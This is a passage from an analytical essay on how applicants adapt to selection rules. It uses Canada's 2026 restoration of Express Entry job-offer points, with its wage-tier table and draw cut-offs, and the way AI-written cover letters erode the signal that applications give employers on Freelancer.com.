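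The cut-off falls by only 5 points, which offsets little of the loss for a candidate who has lost 50. A small group bears large losses, while a much larger group shares the gains. The candidates who lose an invitation are 2.25% of the whole pool but more than a fifth of those with job offers, and a bound for the whole pool would reflect only the first figure.

### The points return

The government had described the removal as temporary. In March 2026, Moosapeta reported in *IRCC plans to bring back job offer points under Express Entry* (2026) that the department intended to reward job offers in high-wage occupations. IRCC held a public consultation, *2026 consultations on potential Express Entry reforms* (2026), from 23 April to 24 May. In its discussion paper, *Consultations on Reforms to Express Entry's Federal High Skilled Programs*, IRCC says that the review drew on analyses of the best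 predictors of immigrants' economic outcomes. Like the college's regression of grades on test scores, these analyses leave open whether a predictor stays accurate once applicants respond to its use. A job offer may predict earnings well while most offers are genuine, but much less well once candidates can profit from fake ones.

The new points took effect on 3 November 2026. *New Express Entry Draw Expectations, CRS Cutoffs, And Trends For November 2026* (Singh, 2026) gives the department's table, which sorts occupations by comparing their median wage with that of the overall Canadian workforce.

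| Occupation's median wage relative to the workforce | Points for a job offer | Bonus for a year or more of Canadian work in the occupation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| at least 2 times | 100 | 70 |
| 1.5 to under 2 times | 70 | 40 |
| 1.3 to under 1.5 times | 50 | 20 |
| below 1.3 times | 0 | 0 |

Candidates can't add the scores from the two routes together, and the department counts only the higher one. The points depend on the occupation's median wage, not on what the candidate would earn.

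An offer in the top tier is now worth twice as many points as most offers were before 2025, so the incentive to buy one may be stronger, at least in those occupations. Candidates also no longer need a labour market impact assessment. Instead, immigration officers judge whether each offer is genuine. *New Express Entry Job Offers Must Pass 9 IRCC Checks* (Singh, 2026) lists what they consider, including whether the employer runs a real business, needs the worker and can pay the wages. It is too early to know whether fraud will return, which depends largely on how well officers spot false offers.

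The department paused invitations for up to two weeks while it recalculated everyone's score. Singh expected cut-offs to rise afterwards because many candidates would gain points and more people would join the pool during the pause. Limited places have the same effect in the college example, where higher scores mostly raise the cut-off.

The published cut-offs can't yet confirm it, because the department holds separate rounds for different kinds of candidates. The last round for people with Canadian work experience before the change had a cut-off of 519. satinderbains (2026) reported cut-offs of 673 for candidates nominated by a province on 23 November (*Express Entry Draw November 23, 2026 Issues 1,999 New ITAs*), 401 for French speakers on 25 November (*Express Entry Draw November 25, 2026 Issues 6,000 New ITAs*), and 547 for people in science and technology occupations on 26 November (*Express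 Entry Draw November 26, 2026 Issues 600 New ITAs*). The gaps between these groups are far larger than any change the new points would be likely to cause. Even within a single category, a before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of the formula with changes in the pool and in the number of invitations.

Separate rounds also violate the bound's assumption that one admission function turns every applicant's score into a chance. A French speaker with 450 points was well above the cut-off on 25 November, while a candidate in a science occupation with 540 points missed the cut-off the next day. Senior managers may have gained more from having their own category than from the old points. *Express Entry Draw #444* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the department invited 250 of them in September 2026, with a cut-off of 389. That is 130 points below the 519 needed in the last round for people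 with Canadian experience. An institution can therefore offset or undo a change in its weights by changing which applicants it compares with each other.

### When good writing became cheap

The effort needed to apply can also change while the rule stays the same. A good cover letter used to take time and skill, but AI models can now write one in seconds. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) study how this affects hiring on the online marketplace Freelancer.com, where an employer may receive around 60 applications within minutes. As the Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* explains, a well-written application once helped employers tell good freelancers from bad ones when they had little to go on besides price.

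A letter written by AI can replace the applicant's own writing altogether. Differences between applicants then disappear from the letters, even though the applicants differ as much as before. The linear model would miss this harm because it assumes that effort adds to the baseline. Under that assumption, making writing easier for everyone would improve each letter by the same amount, and the best writers would still have the best letters, so the model would predict little harm.

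How much an employer loses depends on how informative the letters were. Suppose that the quality of a letter and its writer's ability are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.7, and that the employer hires whoever wrote the best of 60 letters. On average, that person's ability is 1.62 standard deviations above the mean. If AI halves the correlation, the figure falls to 0.81. If AI makes all the letters equally good, the employer is in effect choosing at random, and the figure falls to zero.

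In that case, able freelancers who write well would lose much of their advantage and weaker ones would gain, even though no employer had changed its rule. A college that scores application essays faces a similar problem. It could shift weight from the essay to a supervised exam, but that rule change would also hurt some applicants. Whether or not it did, the college couldn't use essays from earlier years to estimate σ or E, because applicants wrote those essays themselves.

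### The same applicant under two rules

None of these cases measures what the bound limits, the change in one applicant's chance of admission between two published rules.

Colombia used the same formula from 1994 to 2003, but officials learned it during that period. Municipalities generally interviewed each household only once, so researchers can't compare the same family's scores before and after officials learned the formula. Camacho and Conover had to infer the altered scores from the shape of the whole score distribution.

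The Kenyan experiment comes closer, because the same people faced different rules in different weeks. But a person's phone use varies from week to week for other reasons, and the app paid people instead of accepting or rejecting them. The researchers report each rule's average error, which doesn't show how many people would have done better under the other rule.

Canada's immigration department could take the candidates in the pool on 25 March 2025, score each one with and without the job-offer points, and count who would have received an invitation under each formula. That would measure the reweighting term and the shift in the cut-off, but not the effort term, because nobody can observe which candidates would have kept looking for a job offer, or paid for one, if the points had stayed.
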